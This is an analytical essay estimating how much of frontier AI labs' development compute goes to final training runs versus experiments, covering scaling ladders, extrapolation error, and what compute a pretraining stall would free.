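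A statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shows that compute can't account for all of it. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, as Epoch AI reports. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, including the compute that served customers. So even if OpenAI had served no customers at all, at least $2 billion of its research and development expense would have been something other than compute. (This assumes that Brockman's figure and the accounts record spending at about the same time, which they may not if OpenAI paid for some compute in advance.)

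There are two rough ways to estimate how much of the $19 billion went to compute. Projections had put OpenAI's development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, or 47%. Epoch AI's $5 billion compute estimate for 2024 was 64% of that year's audited research and development spending, and the same proportion in 2025 would give about $12 billion. Either figure leaves several billion dollars of Brockman's total for serving customers, as expected.

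The share of compute spending attributed to final runs depends heavily on the denominator. If final runs again cost $480 million, they would be about 5% of $9 billion, 4% of $12 billion or 2.5% of $19 billion. Using the whole accounting category would understate their share by up to half.

The conclusion that final runs were a minority of development compute doesn't depend on this choice. To make up most of $9 billion in development compute, they would have had to cost more than $4.5 billion, over nine times the 2024 estimate. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship release of 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore provides the best evidence that final runs were still a minority at a frontier lab in 2025, although nobody has published a full estimate of its final runs for that year.

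The only figure for 2026 is the $50 billion total. If half of it was for development, final runs would have to cost more than $12.5 billion to make up most of the development spending. That is about 25 times the figure for Grok 4. Runs may have become much more expensive since then, but probably not 25 times more expensive in one year.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of a final run without the cost of the development behind it. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company gave the training time of DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H800 chips:

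| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

DeepSeek multiplied the total GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It said this figure covered only the model's official training and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people nevertheless took it for the cost of developing the model.

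The report also mentions a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Running all year, those chips would supply about 17.9 million GPU-hours, of which the final run would be 16%. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation. Those would supply 438 million GPU-hours a year, and the run would be well under 1%. DeepSeek also trained other models and used chips to serve customers, so neither percentage is an estimate of its final-run share. But the gap between them shows that the price of a run is weak evidence of the development budget.

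Amodei similarly argued in the essay that DeepSeek's total spending as a company, as opposed to its spending on one model, was not vastly different from that of American labs. He had an interest in that conclusion because he led a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, a rare first-hand figure for a run at a frontier lab. If Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold from $433 million in 2023, it was about $1.7 billion in 2024. If 60% of that went to development, as in 2025, development spending was about $1 billion, and a $40 million run would be 4% of it. Anthropic released other models that year, including the larger Claude 3 Opus, so the total share for final runs was higher. For final runs to make up half of development spending,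 however, the other runs together would have had to cost more than ten times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Open models with both numbers

The Allen Institute for AI has measured both development and final training for two sets of its open models, with very different results. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, covered models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters, trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens. They found that development, meaning only the work outside the final training runs, had about half the environmental impact of those runs. The final runs therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total impact.

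For Olmo 3, the institute's later family, final runs took only 17.8% of GPU-hours. They took about the same share of energy, 19%, so the unit of measurement doesn't explain the drop. Some of it is probably a real change in how the institute develops models. Olmo 3 includes models that reason at length, and working out how to train those takes experiments that the earlier models didn't need. But the earlier study also covered a long series of models, and more runs count as final when a developer releases many of the models it trains.

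The earlier result, measured from the developer's own records, is the clearest exception to the pattern at the companies. It shows that a lab can build useful language models while spending most of its compute on final runs. But it is weak evidence about frontier labs, which have much more money for experiments and fewer published recipes to follow.

An older case, BLOOM, falls in between. BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) found that the final run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. The whole project, including intermediate models and evaluation, used 1,163 megawatt-hours, so the final run's share was 37%. BigScience also released smaller versions of BLOOM, and counting their training as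 final runs would raise the share somewhat.

Total compute was therefore about 1.5 times that of the final runs for the earlier Allen Institute models, 2.7 times for BLOOM and 5.6 times for Olmo 3. OpenAI's estimated multiple for 2024 is about 10. The multiple doesn't consistently rise with model size, since BLOOM had far more parameters than any Olmo model but a lower multiple than Olmo 3. The projects also differed in their goals, their budgets and what they counted, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

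Final runs thus probably remained a minority of development compute at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The same is likely true for 2026, but the public figures for that year include only totals, not the cost of final runs.

| Disclosure | Period | Numerator | Denominator | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share-offering filing | January–June 2026 | Serving customers, under a third | $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure | Development compute was probably about $6 billion or more; no final-run share |
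| Anthropic's compute snapshot | July 13–20, 2026 | Safety research, about 6% | Development compute for the week | Safety's share; no final-run share |
| Anthropic's estimated spending | 2025 | Development compute, $4.1 billion | $6.8 billion of compute | Final runs were a minority unless they cost over $2 billion |
| OpenAI's audited accounts | 2025 | Research and development, about $19 billion | About $34 billion of spending | An upper limit on development compute; no final-run share |
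| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Final run, $5.576 million | Not disclosed | The price of one run |
| Allen Institute models up to 13 billion parameters | Series studied in 2025 | Final runs, 100 units of impact | 150 units, including development | Final-run share of about 67% |
| Olmo 3 | Development of the whole family | Final runs, about 1.5 million GPU-hours | 8.34 million GPU-hours | Final-run share of about 18%, without synthetic data |
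| BLOOM | 2021–2022 | Final run, 433 megawatt-hours | 1,163 megawatt-hours | Final-run share of about 37% |

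## Why finding out what works costs more than the final run

A final training run follows a recipe: a network design, a mix of training text and many numerical settings. Theory can't yet predict which recipe will work best, so labs train networks to find out. Ted Moskovitz leads the Anthropic team that studies how to turn compute into better models. According to Air Street Press' interview with him, *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), such experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run.

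The risk of wasting the final run on a bad recipe can't fully explain why labs spend so much on experiments. A lab that spends nine times as much on experiments as on its final run, about the ratio Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, could instead do one run ten times larger. For that one model, the experiments beat the larger run only if they cut the compute needed to reach a given performance more than tenfold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that this compute falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut takes around two years.

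Spending on experiments makes more sense when a lab counts the benefit over several models, because an optimizer it develops this year also improves next year's run, which may be much larger. A run ten times the size would also need far more chips and training text, and would probably produce a model that costs more to serve. But the experiments are only worth the money if the recipes chosen from them work at full size, and most of the evidence comes from much smaller networks.

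### A scaling ladder, step by step

Labs test recipes on a scaling ladder, a series of training runs at increasing budgets. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe one for comparing network designs. It has five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, so even the largest is about 12,000 times smaller than Olmo 3's main pretraining run. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Train at several sizes. At each budget, researchers train four to six networks. The budget is fixed, so a larger network gets fewer tokens, and some size in the middle gives the lowest loss (a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token). For each size they may also try 16 combinations of learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and batch size, the number of tokens in each update.
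2. Fit a curve. The lowest losses usually lie close to L(C) = L∞ + a / Cᵇ. Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b describe how quickly the loss approaches it.
3. Extrapolate. Putting the final run's budget into the formula gives a forecast of its loss.
4. Compare recipes. Researchers repeat the process for the other recipe on the same data. They often convert the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain. If the old recipe needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10²⁴, the gain is 3.

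The compute needed depends mostly on how much tuning the researchers do. One run at each of the five budgets takes 1.44 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only 44% more than the largest run. Training four to six sizes at each budget takes 5.8 × 10²⁰ to 8.6 × 10²⁰. Trying 16 settings for every size takes about 10²², or roughly 90 to 140 times the largest run. Wang and colleagues let researchers reuse the old design's settings when the new design is similar. This takes much less compute, but it favors the old design if the new one needs different settings.

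After the ladder, Wang and colleagues train a billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens to see whether the gain holds with longer training. This run takes nearly ten times the compute of the ladder's largest run. They compare only finished runs, because rankings can reverse when the learning rate falls near the end of training. So a lab can't safely save compute by stopping a test early when one recipe is ahead.

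Ladders can forecast loss very well. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of an open project's test models, describes a forecast that the team registered before a run of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, although the largest run used to make it took about 300 times less compute. But the whole exercise used much more compute than that smaller run. *Meta Models* (2026) lists 81 runs at the smaller budgets and six more at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, which tested the forecast along the way. Those six alone used a third as much compute as the target run, all for a single recipe.

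Even a 0.2% error in forecasting loss matters when recipes are close, because loss falls so slowly with compute that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve with b equal to 0.093 for a modern transformer, the standard design for language models. On that curve, 0.2% of the loss at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 9% of the compute. A lab whose forecasts had that error couldn't establish that a new recipe saves 5% of the compute, unless the errors for the two recipes happened to cancel.

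### What nine times the final run buys

Suppose a lab plans a final run costing $100 million and has $900 million for tests.

| Size of test | Cost of one run | Runs if the whole budget goes to this size | Runs if each size gets $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the final run | $100,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | $1 million | 900 | 300 |
| 10% | $10 million | 90 | 30 |

A test that uses 1% of the final run's compute trains a network a tenth the size of the final one, and a test that uses 0.1% trains one about a thirtieth the size. This is because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters when parameters and training tokens increase in proportion.

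Each idea needs several runs. If the lab tries every idea at four learning rates and repeats each trial from three random starting points to average out noise, the 3,000 smallest runs cover 250 ideas. The lab could then give the best 50 ideas six runs each at 1% of the final run's compute, and the best ten of those three runs each at 10%. Testing those last ten ideas would take as much compute as testing all 250 in the smallest runs.

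The lab still wouldn't know whether the ten changes work together. Ten changes can make 1,023 combinations, and testing each combination once at 1% would cost $1.02 billion, more than the entire budget. Testing the changes separately and multiplying the gains is much cheaper, but it can be badly wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and reversed four improvements, one at a time and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to 3.55, whereas the combined gain was only 1.33. (Another way of measuring the combined gain gave 2.7, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.)

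A real lab would get fewer tests than this, because tests use only part of the experiment compute. On the other hand, it wouldn't test every idea so thoroughly. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report from the developer Inclusion AI, describes a standard series of small runs for testing an idea. The series, which the company calls a wind tunnel, takes about 1% as much compute as full training. At that rate, testing a hundred ideas would take about as much compute as the final run.

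### Making small tests more informative

One way to save compute is to tune settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, but a method called maximal update parametrization, or μP, rescales the network so that the best base learning rate stays the same. If the hidden layers become four times wider, for example, μP divides their learning rate by four and their random starting values by two. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a network of 40 million parameters and used the settings for one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

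More recent work supports the method for larger models, at least when the change in size is modest. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that the best learning rate carried over from a model with 5.6 billion parameters to one with 20.7 billion. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

But a final run usually differs from a test in more than width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked across widths in experiments on image models but failed on a much deeper network. Longer training also calls for a lower learning rate. Under the cube-root rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), a run eight times longer should use half the rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the transfer works mainly early in training, unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a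 setting that steadily shrinks the parameters.

Another approach is to tune small networks much more thoroughly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small tests got a bad reputation because researchers tuned them too little. The team trained networks of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. With four settings per size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 they could accurately predict the loss of the larger networks.

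Small networks need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher would need 37 tries at the smaller size to have a 95% chance of finding at least one good setting, but only ten at the larger. The small runs still use far less compute, since one run at a billion parameters takes as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

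Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on the old question of whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, should go before or after each block. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters. This is encouraging, but they knew the answer in advance, and the result depended on assuming that both designs had the same loss floor. When they let the floors differ, the extrapolated curves eventually favored putting the layers after each block. They still chose to put them before, partly because that design was easier to tune and did better near the sizes they had measured.

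Labs also want to predict scores on tests of skills such as mathematics or programming, which are harder to forecast than loss. A small network may give the right answer a probability of 1%, and a somewhat larger one 5%, yet both score zero if their top answer is always wrong. Marin's researchers saw this below about 10²¹ FLOP, where scores stayed near chance while the probabilities improved smoothly. They therefore extrapolate the probabilities first, then use results from other models to convert them into scores.

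Predicting scores directly can also work when the final run is only a few times larger than the test runs. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below three percentage points for training budgets up to 6.7 times those used in the fit. That range would include predicting a final run from a test with 15% of its budget, but not from one with 1%.

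### Where the predictions fail

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the curve's exponent, b, matters more the further a lab extrapolates from its tests to the final run. Suppose b is really 0.093 and a lab's estimate is off by 0.005. If its largest test is 10% the size of the final run, the mistake is equivalent to misjudging compute by about 13%. That rises to 28% if the test is 1% the size of the final run, and to 45% if it is 0.1%. Uncertainty about the loss floor adds to this error. Lourie and colleagues found that separate samples of 128 runs at each size agreed well near the data but gave very different floors.

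The best-known failure was over how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that labs should increase network size much faster than the amount of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling, after their model. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later traced the disagreement to three details: how the researchers counted the last layer's compute, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned the optimizer separately at each size.

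These details made a large difference in bigger runs. The two rules perform almost equally well at about 10²⁰ FLOP, so a test of that size would have shown little difference. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP under the older rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as the newer rule would need, so 73% of the run is wasted. Such results are also hard for outsiders to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their curves.

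Choices about training data may be the hardest to test on small models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that large models trained for long enough did best with no filter. A lab that relied on small tests would have thrown away useful data.

Small models can also rank data mixes in the wrong order. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, the correlation between small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose above 0.92 when the small models used much lower learning rates. This change improves the ranking with little extra compute, but it doesn't show how much better the top-ranked mix will be.

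Thorough tuning won't solve the data problem either. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have the same skills, which holds only when the training data stays the same. They also cite earlier work in which 39% of skill tests improved predictably with scale. They therefore recommend their method for changes to the model, not the data.

### Barnett's 36 innovations

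Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much compute people had used to develop successful ideas. He collected 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier versions they were based on. For each innovation, he estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and added them up. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips where he could find it.

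The totals range from almost nothing to 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible amount. Many of these nine are ways of doing the same calculation faster or spreading it over more chips, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, one method for dividing a model among chips used machines with the combined speed of several hundred H100s.

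Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Barnett summarizes this as a doubling every year. The total computing speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Because a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, researchers must also have been spending more. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

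Barnett then simulated limits on compute by counting how many of the innovations would have fit under them. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that the simulation exaggerates their effect, because researchers facing a limit would use compute more carefully or run their chips for longer.

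However, the experiments have changed a lot over time, which the average does not show. In Barnett's table, a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed exactly half of the innovations, but none of the eight from 2024. Those eight typically used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the compute of Olmo 3's main pretraining run. The result for hardware is weaker still, because Barnett had no hardware figures for any of the eight, so his simulation of a hardware limit covers only older work.

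The dataset also leaves out most of the compute used in research. It counts published experiments on ideas that worked, and excludes failed ideas, preliminary tests and later checks at larger sizes. The published experiments behind the 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Olmo 3's main pretraining run and about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A lab that knew in advance which 36 ideas to try could have tested them with very little compute. Most research compute must therefore go to trying ideas that don't work and finding out whether the others still help at full size.

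### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the second of these problems can be severe. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible. They first removed individual improvements from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and found that most had little effect. A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output, made training 1.17 times more efficient, and a better way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times more efficient.

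At this small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models brought the total to 76, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, with the largest transformer at 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with the size of the training run and small tests understate it. The gain is proportional to compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so a thousand times more compute makes the gain about seven times larger.

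Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the largest budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6 to innovations that help equally at every size, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms.

The exact figure deserves little weight. The largest transformer used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute, compared with about 300 for Marin's forecast. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for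 most of the progress under every variation they tried.

They may even have missed some scale dependence, because they assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that estimate much larger gains, which increase with compute. Inclusion AI found the same pattern in more than 300 models and estimated a sevenfold gain for its own design.

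*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favor large runs because compute was growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different methods, so the finding doesn't show that all good ideas need scale.

### How large a useful experiment has to be

Barnett's data suggest that researchers can show an idea is promising with a tiny fraction of a frontier run's compute. The typical 2024 innovation used about 0.02% of Grok 4's estimated compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a test of this size may measure the innovation's value poorly. The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts the experiments that introduced an idea and mostly leaves out those that confirmed it at larger sizes.

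The transformer would have been hard to miss, since it was well ahead of the LSTM even in small tests. Scale dependence causes more trouble for modest improvements. Suppose a new method has a gain of 3 at full size, and the gain grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did. In a test at 10% of the final run, the gain would be 1.6. At 1% it would be 0.8, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4, so the new method would need more than twice as much compute as the old one. A lab that compared the two methods only at the smallest size would reject an idea that could have cut the compute for its final run by two-thirds.

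Measuring the trend over several sizes could prevent this mistake. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper curve with just eight older GPUs in three days. To detect a smaller difference between recipes, though, a lab would need more careful tuning and more repeats, and it would still have to trust the extrapolation. Forethought argues that larger experiments make the better method more obvious, so choosing it takes less judgment.

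A lab can keep screening ideas on small networks as its final runs grow, but testing the best ones at a fixed fraction of full size takes more compute with every generation. For a run the size of Grok 4, a 1% test would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times the total for the most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's dataset. A 10% test would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

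## How much compute a pretraining stall would free and where it would go

If pretraining stalled, final runs and the tests that prepare for them would no longer need to keep growing. This would bring a successor paradigm closer only if it freed a lot of compute and labs spent that compute on experiments. Based on the published shares of compute, cancelling final runs would free fairly little. Cancelling the large derisking runs might free more, but labs would also want those chips for reinforcement learning and for serving paying customers, and a stall might also shrink their compute budgets.

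### Why labs might stop scaling up

Falling returns are one possible cause of a stall. If ten times the compute no longer produced a noticeably better model, a lab with the chips for a larger run would have no reason to do it.

Pretraining might also stall because labs run short of an input. If they ran out of useful new text, chips would again become available, though labs would probably use many of them to generate synthetic text as a substitute. A stall caused by a shortage of chips or electricity would free no compute, because compute is what labs would lack.

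Finally, a law, an agreement among labs or a company's own safety policy could cap the size of training runs. Labs would still train models up to the cap, so it would free only the compute they had planned to use above it. They would still expect larger runs to work, and might keep preparing for the cap to be lifted.

None of these had halted progress by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research overview with entries up to late November, still states that more compute, power and data consistently lead to better performance. The best evidence against falling returns is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called it the company's largest training run. Clark also said that results on the tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining improved more between the previous model, Sol, and Astra than they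 had between Sol's predecessor and Sol. A better training recipe may explain some of that improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with a stall.

The supply of AI hardware was also still growing. The computing power of newly sold AI chips was increasing about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than in 2023, and the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that the largest site could complete that many in a month, and expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

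Legal thresholds such as the EU's give developers extra duties but don't forbid larger runs. OpenAI paused some training over safety in August 2026, but the pause covered reinforcement learning, and Astra came out about two weeks after the company announced the pause.

### The arithmetic of cancelled runs

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on development compute, with $10 million going to final runs and $90 million to experiments. If it cancels the final runs and moves the money, experiments get $100 million, an increase of 11%. In general, if the final-run share is s, the increase is s / (1 − s). Based on each lab's estimated share, the increase would be about 11% for OpenAI, 14% for Z.ai and 29% for MiniMax.

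Labs often get increases that large. Compute spending has been tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. At those rates, a budget grows by 11% in about a month, and even MiniMax's 29% would take only two to three months.

Those growth rates cover all compute, including what serves customers, and development compute may grow more slowly. OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. At that rate, an 11% increase takes a little over two months. The comparison also overstates growth somewhat because part of the extra spending in 2026 went to higher prices, but neither correction makes 11% a large gain.

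Cancelling every final run is also an extreme assumption. A lab in a stall would still have products to update, so it would keep training models of about the current size and give up only the increase in size. Say the lab's budget was going to triple to $300 million, with $30 million for final runs. If the lab keeps spending $10 million on final runs instead, experiments get $290 million rather than $270 million, or 7% more.

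### The runs that prepare for larger runs

A lab could cancel more than its final runs. Some derisking runs exist only to prepare for a larger final run and would have no purpose without it. The same is true of very large teacher models and scrapped flagships. The final-run share excludes all of these.

The table shows how much this could matter for a lab with a final-run share of 10% if the lab cancelled the final runs and all the preparatory runs and moved all of their compute to other experiments.

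| Preparatory runs' share of development compute | Increase in other experiments | Time to get the same increase from growth of three to four times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | About 1 month |
| 10% | 25% | About 2 months |
| 20% | 43% | 3 to 4 months |
| 30% | 67% | 4 to 6 months |
| 40% | 100% | 6 to 8 months |

Nobody outside the labs knows which row is right. At the French lab Kyutai, the 19 largest runs used 30% of the project's compute, but some of those may have been final runs, and a small speech model is a poor guide to how OpenAI uses compute. The hypothetical lab that divided $900 million equally among three sizes of test would have spent 30% of its development compute on tests at a tenth of full size.

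Even if that share is typical, some of the large tests would still be useful during a stall, because they also show which recipe is best for a model of the current size. A lab under a legal cap would still want to test the recipe for its capped run. A lab facing falling returns might even run a few more large tests, to find out whether a different data mix or network design would restore them. An increase of 10% to 40% in the other experiments seems plausible. Doubling them would be possible only if labs were spending about half their development compute on larger runs and the preparation for them.

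### What happened after GPT-4.5

The closest real example of a pretraining stall began in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he thought OpenAI saw it as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months later. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier generation had used around 100 times more than the one before.

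In Epoch AI's account, pretraining still worked, but OpenAI had found that scaling post-training gave better results for the money. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training compute was also far cheaper, because post-training typically used only about a hundredth as much compute. With the new techniques, a developer could match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, although that figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

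This explains why a smaller model could beat a larger one. Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model is that it lacked the time and the experiment compute. Post-training at scale takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial is slower and more expensive on a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality post-training data. It was under time pressure because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

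OpenAI's spending on development compute grew by about $4 billion from 2024 to 2025. If final runs again cost around $480 million, spending on experiments rose from about $4.5 billion to $8.5 billion. If OpenAI had instead doubled its spending on final runs, experiments would still have received about $8 billion. So nearly all of the increase in experiment spending came from the larger budget rather than from the smaller final run.

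A run on the old trend would have been much larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining according to Transformer. At 30% utilization and $2.12 per chip-hour, that is about $2 billion, or about 430,000 H100s for three months. Compared with that run, the smaller GPT-5 left about a fifth more money for experiments. But OpenAI couldn't have done the larger run in time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, for research and customers combined, and 1.7 million a year later, several months after GPT-5 came out.

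Serving customers took a growing share of the new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that development used almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024 but around half in 2025.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep using so little compute. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from a hundredth of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training would mean scaling up total training compute.

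The prediction held. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he wouldn't discuss the model's size or design. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, and Astra used Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that 400,000 GPUs are due to follow. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but hasn't said how the compute was divided between them.

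The case is instructive partly because it wasn't a real stall. OpenAI already had a technique that gave better returns, and investors were still funding rapid growth. The company responded to a disappointing large run mainly by scaling up that technique, and eighteen months later it was doing its largest run ever. If OpenAI was also looking for a replacement for pretrained transformers during that time, it didn't say so. Labs would have more reason to look for one if post-training had also stopped producing gains, but that assumes much more than a pretraining stall alone.

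### Other uses for the chips

Labs would probably put freed compute into reinforcement learning first, as they did in 2025. It uses the same kinds of chips as pretraining, and labs can scale it up without a fundamental discovery. Much of this compute would go into final runs, so a pretraining stall could leave the final-run share roughly unchanged. Labs would need enough good practice tasks to use the extra compute, and Epoch AI says the supply of such tasks may be a bottleneck.

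Serving customers is the other big use that would compete for the freed compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size has been growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand relative to capacity would roughly triple each year.

The levels are much less certain than the trends. Epoch AI calculated that if Nvidia's latest chips all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for the very long ones typical of coding agents. It put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity could therefore be ample for ordinary chat and already short for agents.

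The companies have behaved as though compute were short. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times, and how OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as its coding assistant Codex reached four million developers a week. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said of the Sora decision that OpenAI had to focus because it was "so compute bottlenecked". A lab that closes a product for lack of chips would surely consider using some of the chips from a cancelled training run to serve customers.

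Labs would also have a financial reason to use the freed compute to serve customers rather than run more experiments. According to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, it earned more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for serving customers. An additional dollar would probably earn less than that average, but an experiment earns nothing until it improves a model.

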